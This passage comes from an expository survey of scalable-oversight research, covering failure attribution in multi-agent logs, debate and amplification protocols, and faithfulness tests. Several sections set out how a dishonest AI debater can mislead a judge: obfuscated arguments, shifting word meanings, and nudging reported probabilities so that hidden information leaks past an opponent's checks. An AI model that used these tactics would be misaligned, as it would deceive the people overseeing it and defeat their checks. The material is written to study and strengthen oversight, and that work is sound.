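Inspection by hand is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experts to look for faulty steps in 289 logs from systems in which several AI agents work together. Each expert took about 31 minutes to inspect a log from a hand-crafted system, and these logs averaged 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tried automated failure attribution, in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the step at which failure became unavoidable.

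The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 expert-labelled failures. Some come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled, and the rest come from a hand-crafted system with longer logs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the accuracies first reported for identifying the step at fault as 25.5% on the first part and 8.8% on the second. Naming the agent is much easier, since a hand-crafted run involves fewer than six agents on average. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often found the right agent but picked the wrong step.

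Results have since improved, partly because of stronger models and partly because of better use of the log's structure. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first turns the log into a graph. An edge joins two pieces of work when the later one reused part of the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A second model starts from a suspect piece of work and follows the edges backward. It may move the blame to an earlier piece only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there, and it stops when no earlier piece explains the failure. This is close to the tree search above, except that the model must first reconstruct the links, which an amplification transcript already contains.

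A fault is also easier to find when the log includes each agent's inputs. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but leave out the instructions and context it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with the inputs included. An agent that could search the log found the decisive step 30% of the time with the complete traces, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Amplification transcripts also record inputs, because they store each subquestion beside its answer.

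| Inspector | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw log | Who&When, algorithm-generated | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence graph | Who&When, algorithm-generated | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw log | Who&When, hand-crafted | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence graph | Who&When, hand-crafted | 63.8% | 29.3% |
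| Searching agent, told the correct answer | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Searching agent, not told the correct answer | TraceElephant | 59.1% | 26.1% |

The last two rows measure part of the advantage that Ought's developers had. Knowing the correct answer to the task raises step accuracy by only about four points. Both inspectors knew that the run had failed, which an overseer might not know.

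Chen and colleagues also tried a binary search, which repeatedly narrows the log to one half. It found the decisive step in 12.9% of runs, compared with 28.1% for a model that read the whole log at once. One likely reason is that half a log, unlike a node in a tree, isn't the answer to a specific question. An inspector can check a node by asking whether 47 × 6 is 282, but deciding whether the error happened in the first forty steps of a log may require understanding all forty.

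Low step accuracy may be partly due to the labels. In and colleagues asked their experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts differed over what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search where another would accept a calculation in code. In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that benchmarks with one correct step penalise reasonable answers.

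Agreement can be much higher when the task is to choose a single critical step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps. Ambiguous labels therefore explain some of the models' errors, but probably not most of them on shorter, well-defined tasks.

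Benchmark builders can avoid disputed labels by planting the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders kept only errors that turned success into failure. They therefore know which error caused each failure, but planted errors can be recognisable by signs of the planting rather than by the mistake itself.

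Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. In one, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. Spotting the error should require comparing the two steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the planted step in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple word classifier that scored each step separately found it in all 311, so the injected text evidently had distinctive wording.

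In nearly all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a model trained on such labels can learn to locate the error by where the reasoning stops. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Given Xu and Gao's audit, a near-perfect score on those runs doesn't establish that a model can check one step against another.

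Natural failures are a better test of fault-finding than injected errors. On another benchmark, which contains both, a word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The language model evidently used more than surface wording, but it still missed almost half of the natural failures.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it and rerunning the system fixes the result, rather than by comparing it with a label. Ought's oracle selector worked similarly. This is a good test of whether a diagnosis is useful, but a fix can work without being at the earliest cause. For example, replacing 1682 with 1692 at the top of the tree also fixes the result and leaves the copy of X that answered 272 as unreliable as before.

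### Right answers from wrong steps

Every search described so far starts from a failure, so it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose one copy of X answers 1400 for 47 × 30 and another answers 292 for 47 × 6. Both leaves are wrong, but H adds them and gets 1692, the correct answer for 47 × 36. An overseer who checks only the top answer has no reason to look further, and the same copies could fail on the next product.

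A sample run from Ought's placebo study contains a less artificial case. The trial compared the antibiotic azithromycin with a placebo that came in an identically labelled bottle. Although the branch about trial arms described the identical bottle, it answered that participants could tell which arm they were in, and so it returned "unclear". The paragraph branch found the placebo, and the program gave the right answer. The same mistake recurred in other papers, even though the procedure as a whole was right 98% of the time.

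In *TRACE*, Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent errors" for wrong steps that still lead to a right answer. Their method is meant to expose such errors in models that answer questions about images and diagrams. It splits a problem into subquestions and records which depend on which. The model then answers them all several times, and the researchers compare the attempts. Subanswers that vary between attempts are suspect even if the final answer is right.

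Agreement between attempts is informative but far from conclusive. When GPT-4.1 answered science and mathematics questions, about 74% of the attempts that the method classed as reliable reached the correct answer, and about 80% of those it classed as unreliable were wrong. An overseer without an answer key could use agreement to decide what to inspect first, but would still accept many wrong answers.

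Imani and colleagues also define a First Failure Step, which is the earliest subanswer that contributes to a wrong final answer. In practice, they look for the first subanswer that differs from the majority. The measure applies only when the final answer is wrong, so it cannot locate silent errors. It can also pick the wrong step when the majority is mistaken, as a worked example in "TRACE" appears to show.

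The problem has a circle with centre O, a point A on the circle, and a line from D that touches the circle at C. The angle at D is 40°, which makes angle COD 50°. One attempt gave angle AOC as 130° and concluded that angle A was 65°, when the correct answer is 25°. Most attempts gave angle AOC as 80°, so Imani and colleagues identify 130° as the first failure. They explain that angle A is half of angle AOC.

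But half of 80° is 40°, so the majority's value doesn't lead to 25° by that rule either. If A, O and D lie on one line, as they usually do in this kind of problem, angle AOC is 180° − 50° = 130°, which matches the attempt. OA and OC are both radii, so the other two angles of triangle AOC are equal, and each is (180° − 130°) / 2 = 25°. On this reading the subanswer was right, and the attempt went wrong at the last step by halving 130°. The method reported a wrong leaf when the fault was in the combination. An inspector who had worked out angle AOC independently would have traced the fault to that last step.

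### The question nobody asked

In some failures no recorded step is wrong. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where a run succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state. For each failed run, they replayed the agent's actions to look for one that made the right state unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still attainable.

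In benchmarks that require a decisive step, even these omissions need a step labeled as decisive. Naagarajan and Streif label the point at which the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time across their tests. On failures where replay had confirmed a decisive action, the same rule did little better than chance. A high attribution score on omissions may therefore mean only that the inspector has learned where these labels usually fall.

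Omissions are also hard to detect from the transcript. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones. A successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message. The researchers could tell them apart because they could compare them against the database.

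Many judgements cannot be checked against a database. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate proposal, gives an example in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He starts from an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names received significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

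Irving then imagines people using amplification to decide whether such a candidate is suitable. None of them wants to be racist, and it doesn't occur to them that they might be. They split the question into smaller ones, and prejudice slightly affects each answer. Asking whether the candidate's name was influencing them would have exposed the mistake, but nobody asks. Irving concludes that a human decomposition has to be complete.

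The resulting tree might contain questions about the candidate's education, experience and writing, each answered "adequate" where the same résumé under another name would have earned "good". An inspector searching the tree finds no error to trace, because there is no independent reason to think the top answer is wrong, each subanswer is a defensible reading of the résumé, and the recommendation follows from the subanswers. An inspector who shares the prejudice would also agree with each step.

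Splitting the work could prevent this if the helpers who judge education and experience never saw the name. But someone would first have to think of hiding the name, and that thought was missing from the tree. Irving sees an advantage for debate here, since an opposing agent can suggest that the name is influencing the judge even if no human involved had considered it. The callback experiment exposed the bias by comparing responses to the same résumé under two names. The tree for a single application contains only one name, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

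## What a debate transcript shows and what it hides

A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, so its transcript is a sample of that tree chosen by the debaters. A debater who pursues the influence of the candidate's name, for example, has to leave other questions unexamined.

### One path, chosen by the debaters

If a debate lasts six statements and the debaters have ten reasonable statements to choose from at every turn, there are a million possible debates, and the transcript records one of them. An inspector can open any branch of a written decomposition, but a debate transcript omits the branches not taken, so seeing one requires holding another debate.

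If an auditor drew 20 of Alice's many claims at random and found them all correct, the auditor could be fairly confident that fewer than one in seven of her claims were wrong. But debaters pick claims in order to win, so how much an auditor can infer about the rest depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob says nothing about 47 × 30 = 1410, the figure may be right, Bob may be unable to tell, or he may have found a better target.

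Irving and colleagues intend a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so a debater who leaves the others unanswered has not conceded them. They worry that judges will find this unnatural. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and his opponent Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one.

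The original design also lets debaters choose their answers and resign when they are losing, so a debater's decision to keep arguing carries some information. Experiments often remove these choices. The prompts used by Carro and colleagues assign each debater a statement, forbid it to concede, and describe winning as the primary objective. A transcript from such an experiment contains the case each debater could make for its assigned side, but it is no evidence of which side the debater thought was right.

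### A judge with a narrow window

The judge may not be able to follow even the one path. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this can be enough. An amateur can judge a game of Go between professionals by checking that each move obeys the rules and then counting the final score. In the prime-counting debate, the judge needs only the current range, Alice's count for it and her counts for its two halves, because each statement includes everything required for the next check.

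A harder case is a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Eventually they reach an inference like this: X is the left adjoint of Y, there is only one Y, and nothing has more than one left adjoint, so there is only one X. If Alice accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, the judge can rule against her without knowing what a left adjoint is. She can't keep retreating to earlier statements, because she committed at the start to Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect this procedure to make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge such debates reliably.

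Checking individual steps can miss a fault that appears only when the steps are taken together. Suppose Alice supports a ridership forecast with a day-by-day simulation in which each day has a 50% chance of rain, and she gets to pick the weather. She makes it rain 30 days in a row. Any three of those days look ordinary, but the whole run has a probability of about one in a billion. An honest opponent can sometimes expose the trick by tracking a total, such as the number of wet days. Irving and colleagues, who raise this problem for simulations that involve chance, doubt that a revealing measure always exists.

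In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a transcript a judge needs to read in principle. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob either accepts her work or gives the position of one operation whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that position, the result and the two inputs. For a computation of 2²⁰ operations (about a million), the position takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

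The same technique works for every problem that a debate of manageable length can decide, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows which operation is wrong. If he has to guess, the judge learns almost nothing about the other million operations from the 23 bits.

### Tactics found in human debates

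A team at OpenAI began testing debate mechanisms with people in 2019. The aim, according to Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, was to let evaluators get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the debates about physics problems that followed. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be too hard for them.

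The debates brought out several ways for a dishonest debater to gain an advantage, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the next round covers one of them |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can dispute which answer the claims support |
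| Make a vague statement and later pick its most convenient meaning | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that made the statement |
| Return to the same question whenever it controls the topic | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |

The third tactic is especially hard to catch when only a small part of the debate is visible, because the two uses of a word may be many statements apart. Suppose Alice says that a new line "serves the hospital". When Bob complains about the distance, she says she meant a shuttle bus, and when he complains about the cost of the bus, she says she meant a station at the door. Under the new rule, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the moment she made the statement what she meant. That copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob attacked later, so it can't tailor its answer. Researchers can't copy a human debater,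 so one substitute they used was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

The researchers also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

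A careful reader can spot dodged questions and shifting meanings in a debate transcript. Barnes and Christiano also encountered a tactic that such a reader can't spot there, and they found no rule that stops it.

### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many plausible steps, and neither debater can feasibly find the one that is wrong. The problem arises when six things hold:

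1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A few wrong steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so large that random checks would probably miss them.
4. Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some honest arguments are equally long and equally easy to sink, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about those.
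6. The honest debater can't convince the judge that its opponent would be able to find a flaw if there were one.

The judge then sees much the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, a dispute over how likely it is to contain a mistake, and a checked step that turns out to be right. If the judge trusts such arguments, liars can win with them, but distrusting them also means rejecting true conclusions that need long arguments.

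Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. An honest debater can show that the number isn't prime using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the dishonest debater says the number is prime and so has no prime factor up to its square root. The dishonest debater then splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by repeating the process. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

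They doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But a debater can build the same pattern from logic alone. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". It then defends each of those with a further statement of the same kind, B or C:

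```
F
├── A
│   ├── 1.1  if B, then A
│   └── 1.2  if 1.1, then A
└── if A, then F
    ├── 2.1  if C, then (if A, then F)
    └── 2.2  if 2.1, then (if A, then F)
```

An "if" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Whatever the facts about A, B and C, exactly one of the four lowest claims is false:

| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
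| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

Debaters who don't know whether A, B and C are true can only say that each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further round of splitting halves that chance.

In a real debate, the statements have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest picking a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and resembles something an honest debater would say. After doing this many times, the debater either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false one.

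As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments about such questions looked similar. Two of these arguments already had around 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

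Debaters may know the answer to a question and still be unable to follow the argument about it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system can reach an answer in a few steps even when an argument a human could check would be too long to produce. The debate then has to explore a few branches of an argument that nobody has written out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find any flaw that mattered, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it. They expect amplification to face the same limit, with the obfuscated argument replaced by a tree of questions that includes some X doesn't know how to answer.

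### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe rules, developed with Georgios Piliouras, under which the honest debater doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true, assuming that the ones before it are true.
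3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his earlier estimate for the claim they came from. Alice gains points if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they aren't. If she said the earlier estimate was right, she scores zero. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

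The RSA example shows how this helps Bob. Suppose Alice says the number is prime and splits the possible range of its smallest factor into four equally likely parts, claiming that each is empty. Bob doesn't know which part contains the factor, so he gives the first claim a probability of 3/4. Assuming at each step that the earlier parts are empty, he gives the remaining claims probabilities of 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The product of all four is 0, which matches his view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't predict which way any of his estimates is wrong, and her expected score stays close to zero.

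If Alice's claim is true and Bob denies it, she still comes out ahead because later rounds are worth more points. Round k is worth r^k points, where r is greater than 2. With r = 3, the first four rounds are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81 points, so the fourth is worth more than the first three combined. At some point, Bob must either give an honest estimate that conflicts with his earlier one or have the judge contradict him in the last round. If Alice has been honest throughout, she wins that round and gains more points than she could have lost in all the earlier ones. At equilibrium, therefore, Alice should tell the truth, and Bob can answer her lies using a comparable amount of computation.

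For Alice to win with a true claim, however, her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose her argument depends on 100 steps, all of them true. Bob can give each step a probability of 99%, which implies only about a 37% chance that they are all true. Each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has no large error to point to. An argument with enough independent pieces of evidence avoids this problem because it can survive the loss of some of them, but the judge then needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

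Without a stable argument, Alice still can't gain by lying, but she may be unable to establish the truth. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the 2020 report, praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The problem she had described was how to recognise honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated, since a judge could always stay safe by ignoring them all. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in that report. The stability condition also rules out any proof in which every step must be right. She still sees hope that such arguments will turn out to be rare in practice, or that someone will design a protocol that detects when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw.

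Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that their work offers one route to stability without settling whether most questions have stable arguments. He called for more experiments with people and for datasets that probe obfuscated arguments, because he thinks earlier experiments were too weak to detect the problem. He also acknowledged that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Similar models that can read each other's thoughts might meet this condition, but a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. Systematic human bias is a separate danger, because if people would answer the résumé questions wrongly even after seeing the whole tree, a protocol that explores the tree efficiently can still reach the biased answer.

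### What an unchallenged claim is worth

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, strengthens the guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. Alice has to state how her conclusion depends on the sub-claims. Bob then gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form one of those sets, so Bob picks a wrong sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

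When a conclusion needs a majority of papers and Alice reports that two thirds support it, ρ is 4, so Bob has a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she reports that 50 out of 99 papers support it, one error could reverse the result, and ρ rises to 50. For a proof with n essential steps, ρ is n. The designers set a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses if the ρ of her argument exceeds it.

Over d levels of argument, each debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, 99 sub-claims at each split and ρ = 4, that is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. The full tree, by comparison, has 970,299 leaves. Debate loses this advantage in the logical trick with F, A, B and C. Each claim needs both of its sub-claims, so ρ is only 2, but after ten levels each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the false conclusion,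 no better than picking a leaf at random.

In this protocol, honesty is guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that consults human judgement only through questions and answers can do substantially better. Arguments that a single error can invalidate therefore still take a lot of work to check.

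In an ordinary debate, Bob contests the claim he thinks is weakest, so his choice is a clue to his opinion. Here he draws a sub-claim at random, so he needs to understand only how the argument fits together. The draw doesn't show what he believes, but an overseer can calculate how much evidence each passed check provides.

### Whether judges verify a critique

These guarantees all assume that the judge is right about the last claim. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined what weaker AI judges do with a critique in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic built on the same model argued that the answer was right or wrong, and the judge then labelled the answer. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancy", in which the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. They measured the judges with macro-F1,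 which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, and reviewed the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked anything for itself.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
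| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judges checked less once a critic was present, tending to summarise its argument as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge.

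In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

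In another case, the program failed only when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly listed the program as having a special rule for n = 0. The program printed the wrong answer, 4, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. An overseer who saw only the table might have thought that the judge had tested the program, but comparing the table with the code exposes the error.

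Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Later exchanges may still matter when developers use debate for training, which the experiment didn't test. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on debate, to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

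### Whether the judge found the real flaw

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and an experiment that scores only verdicts counts this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists several early experiments, including one by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, in which debate led to more accurate verdicts than advice from a single agent assigned to a random side. To test whether judges identify the underlying problem, Recchia and colleagues assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or described its errors.

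The first task is to say whether a solution, or in some datasets a single sentence, is correct or flawed. The second is to identify the same error as the expert. A Claude model decides whether the two descriptions match. The first column of scores below uses F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and the second gives the share of errors identified. Human scores are in brackets where the researchers had them.

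| Material | Correct or flawed? | Right error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 (0.55) | 80% (34%) |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 (0.92) | 87% (87%) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 (0.89) | 77% (60%) |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | not scored | 40% (26%) |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The F1 score of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the science solutions were correct and a model that called all of them correct would score 0.67.

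A model can recognize that a solution is flawed without being able to identify the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. When o3 had the correct solution beside the flawed one, it found the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without that help. So a model could find some of the missed errors when it had a correct solution for comparison.

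Scores were lowest for arguments that gave the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. Models and people often missed subtle errors when there was no wrong verdict to alert them. Human experts also disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some apparent failures may reflect ambiguous cases. A debate judge faces the same difficulty when the debater with the right answer supports it with faulty reasoning.

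### Accurate statements that carry a second message

A debate can reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still tell the judge more than the question required. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage can prove the bridge is unsafe using true evidence that points to poor maintenance, so the opponent has no false statement to challenge.

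One analysis uses a simplified debate about a computation with random steps. In each round, one debater reports the probability of the next result. The debater nudges every report slightly up if a hidden hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so an honest opponent must tolerate differences below some threshold. Nudges smaller than an eighth of that threshold barely change the debater's chance of winning.

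The hidden information still accumulates. Ten tosses barely help distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the expected counts are 5,100 and 4,900 heads, with a typical variation of about 50, so the coins are easy to tell apart. In the debate, the information revealed about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the nudge, until little remains to reveal.

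The analysis measures what someone could infer from the messages the judge receives, but it doesn't show that a judge would notice the pattern or change their mind. The design of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) can isolate the effect of presentation on judges, because its prompts keep the evidence, facts and conclusion of each statement fixed and vary only the style that connects them.

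Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a debater's average deviation over many rounds as well as its individual reports. In their model, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose nudges are large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Checking four times as many rounds halves the smallest nudge that the opponent can reliably catch. However, the judge has more work to do, because it must examine a long stretch of the debate instead of a single disputed report.

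## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Correcting a faulty step improves an answer only if the answer depended on that step. An overseer can't tell whether it did just by reading the reasoning, but can find out by changing the step and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

In the tree for 47 × 36, suppose an overseer replaces the reply 282 with 272 and asks H' to combine the replies again:

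```
47 × 36 = ?              H' combines 1410 and 272
├── 47 × 30 = 1410       unchanged
└── 47 × 6  = 272        edited by the overseer
```

If H' now answers 1682, the answer depended on the edited reply. If it still answers 1692, it may have produced the answer without using the reply, or it may have used the reply and corrected the mistake. An unchanged answer is therefore harder to interpret than a changed one. Model outputs are also partly random, so the overseer has to repeat the test and count how often each answer appears.

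If the record already contains the line "1410 + 282 = 1692", changing 282 to 272 in an earlier step may have no effect, because H' can copy the total from the later line. The overseer therefore has to delete everything after the edited step and let the model write it again. Redundant working causes a similar problem. If the tree also works out 40 × 36 + 7 × 36 = 1440 + 252 = 1692 as a check, the edit makes the two totals disagree, and H' may settle on 1692 even though it used both.

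In 2023, Lanham and colleagues developed the first four tests in this table, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. The fifth comes from Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023.

| Test | Applied to 47 × 36 | Result expected of faithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after 47 × 30 = 1410 and ask for the answer | The model no longer reliably answers 1692 |
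| Inserted error | Change 282 to 272 and let the model continue | The answer becomes 1682 |
| Filler | Replace the working with meaningless symbols | The model no longer reliably answers 1692 |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps without changing their meaning | The answer stays 1692 |
| Biased context | Add "I think it's 1592" to the question | The answer stays 1692, or the steps mention the remark |

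Truncation, inserted errors and filler test whether the model used the steps, while the biased-context test checks whether the record is complete.

### Decomposition compared with chain of thought

A tree of subquestions might pass these tests more easily than ordinary written reasoning does. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, made the first direct comparison. They gave a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 a total of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Two collections contained questions that need several steps, one covered elementary science, and one covered common misconceptions. The model reasoned in three ways:

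- Chain of thought: it wrote free-form steps and then answered.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: it wrote subquestions and subanswers one after another in a single text, with the original question in view throughout.
- Factored decomposition: it wrote subquestions, and separate calls to the model answered them, each seeing only its own subquestion. The model put the replies into the remaining subquestions and continued until it had enough to answer.

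One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, one call returns 1996 for The Shins and another returns 2004 for Paramore. A final call receives the original question with both dates and returns yes. This is a small amplification tree in which the same model answers every call, but the model is not trained on the results.

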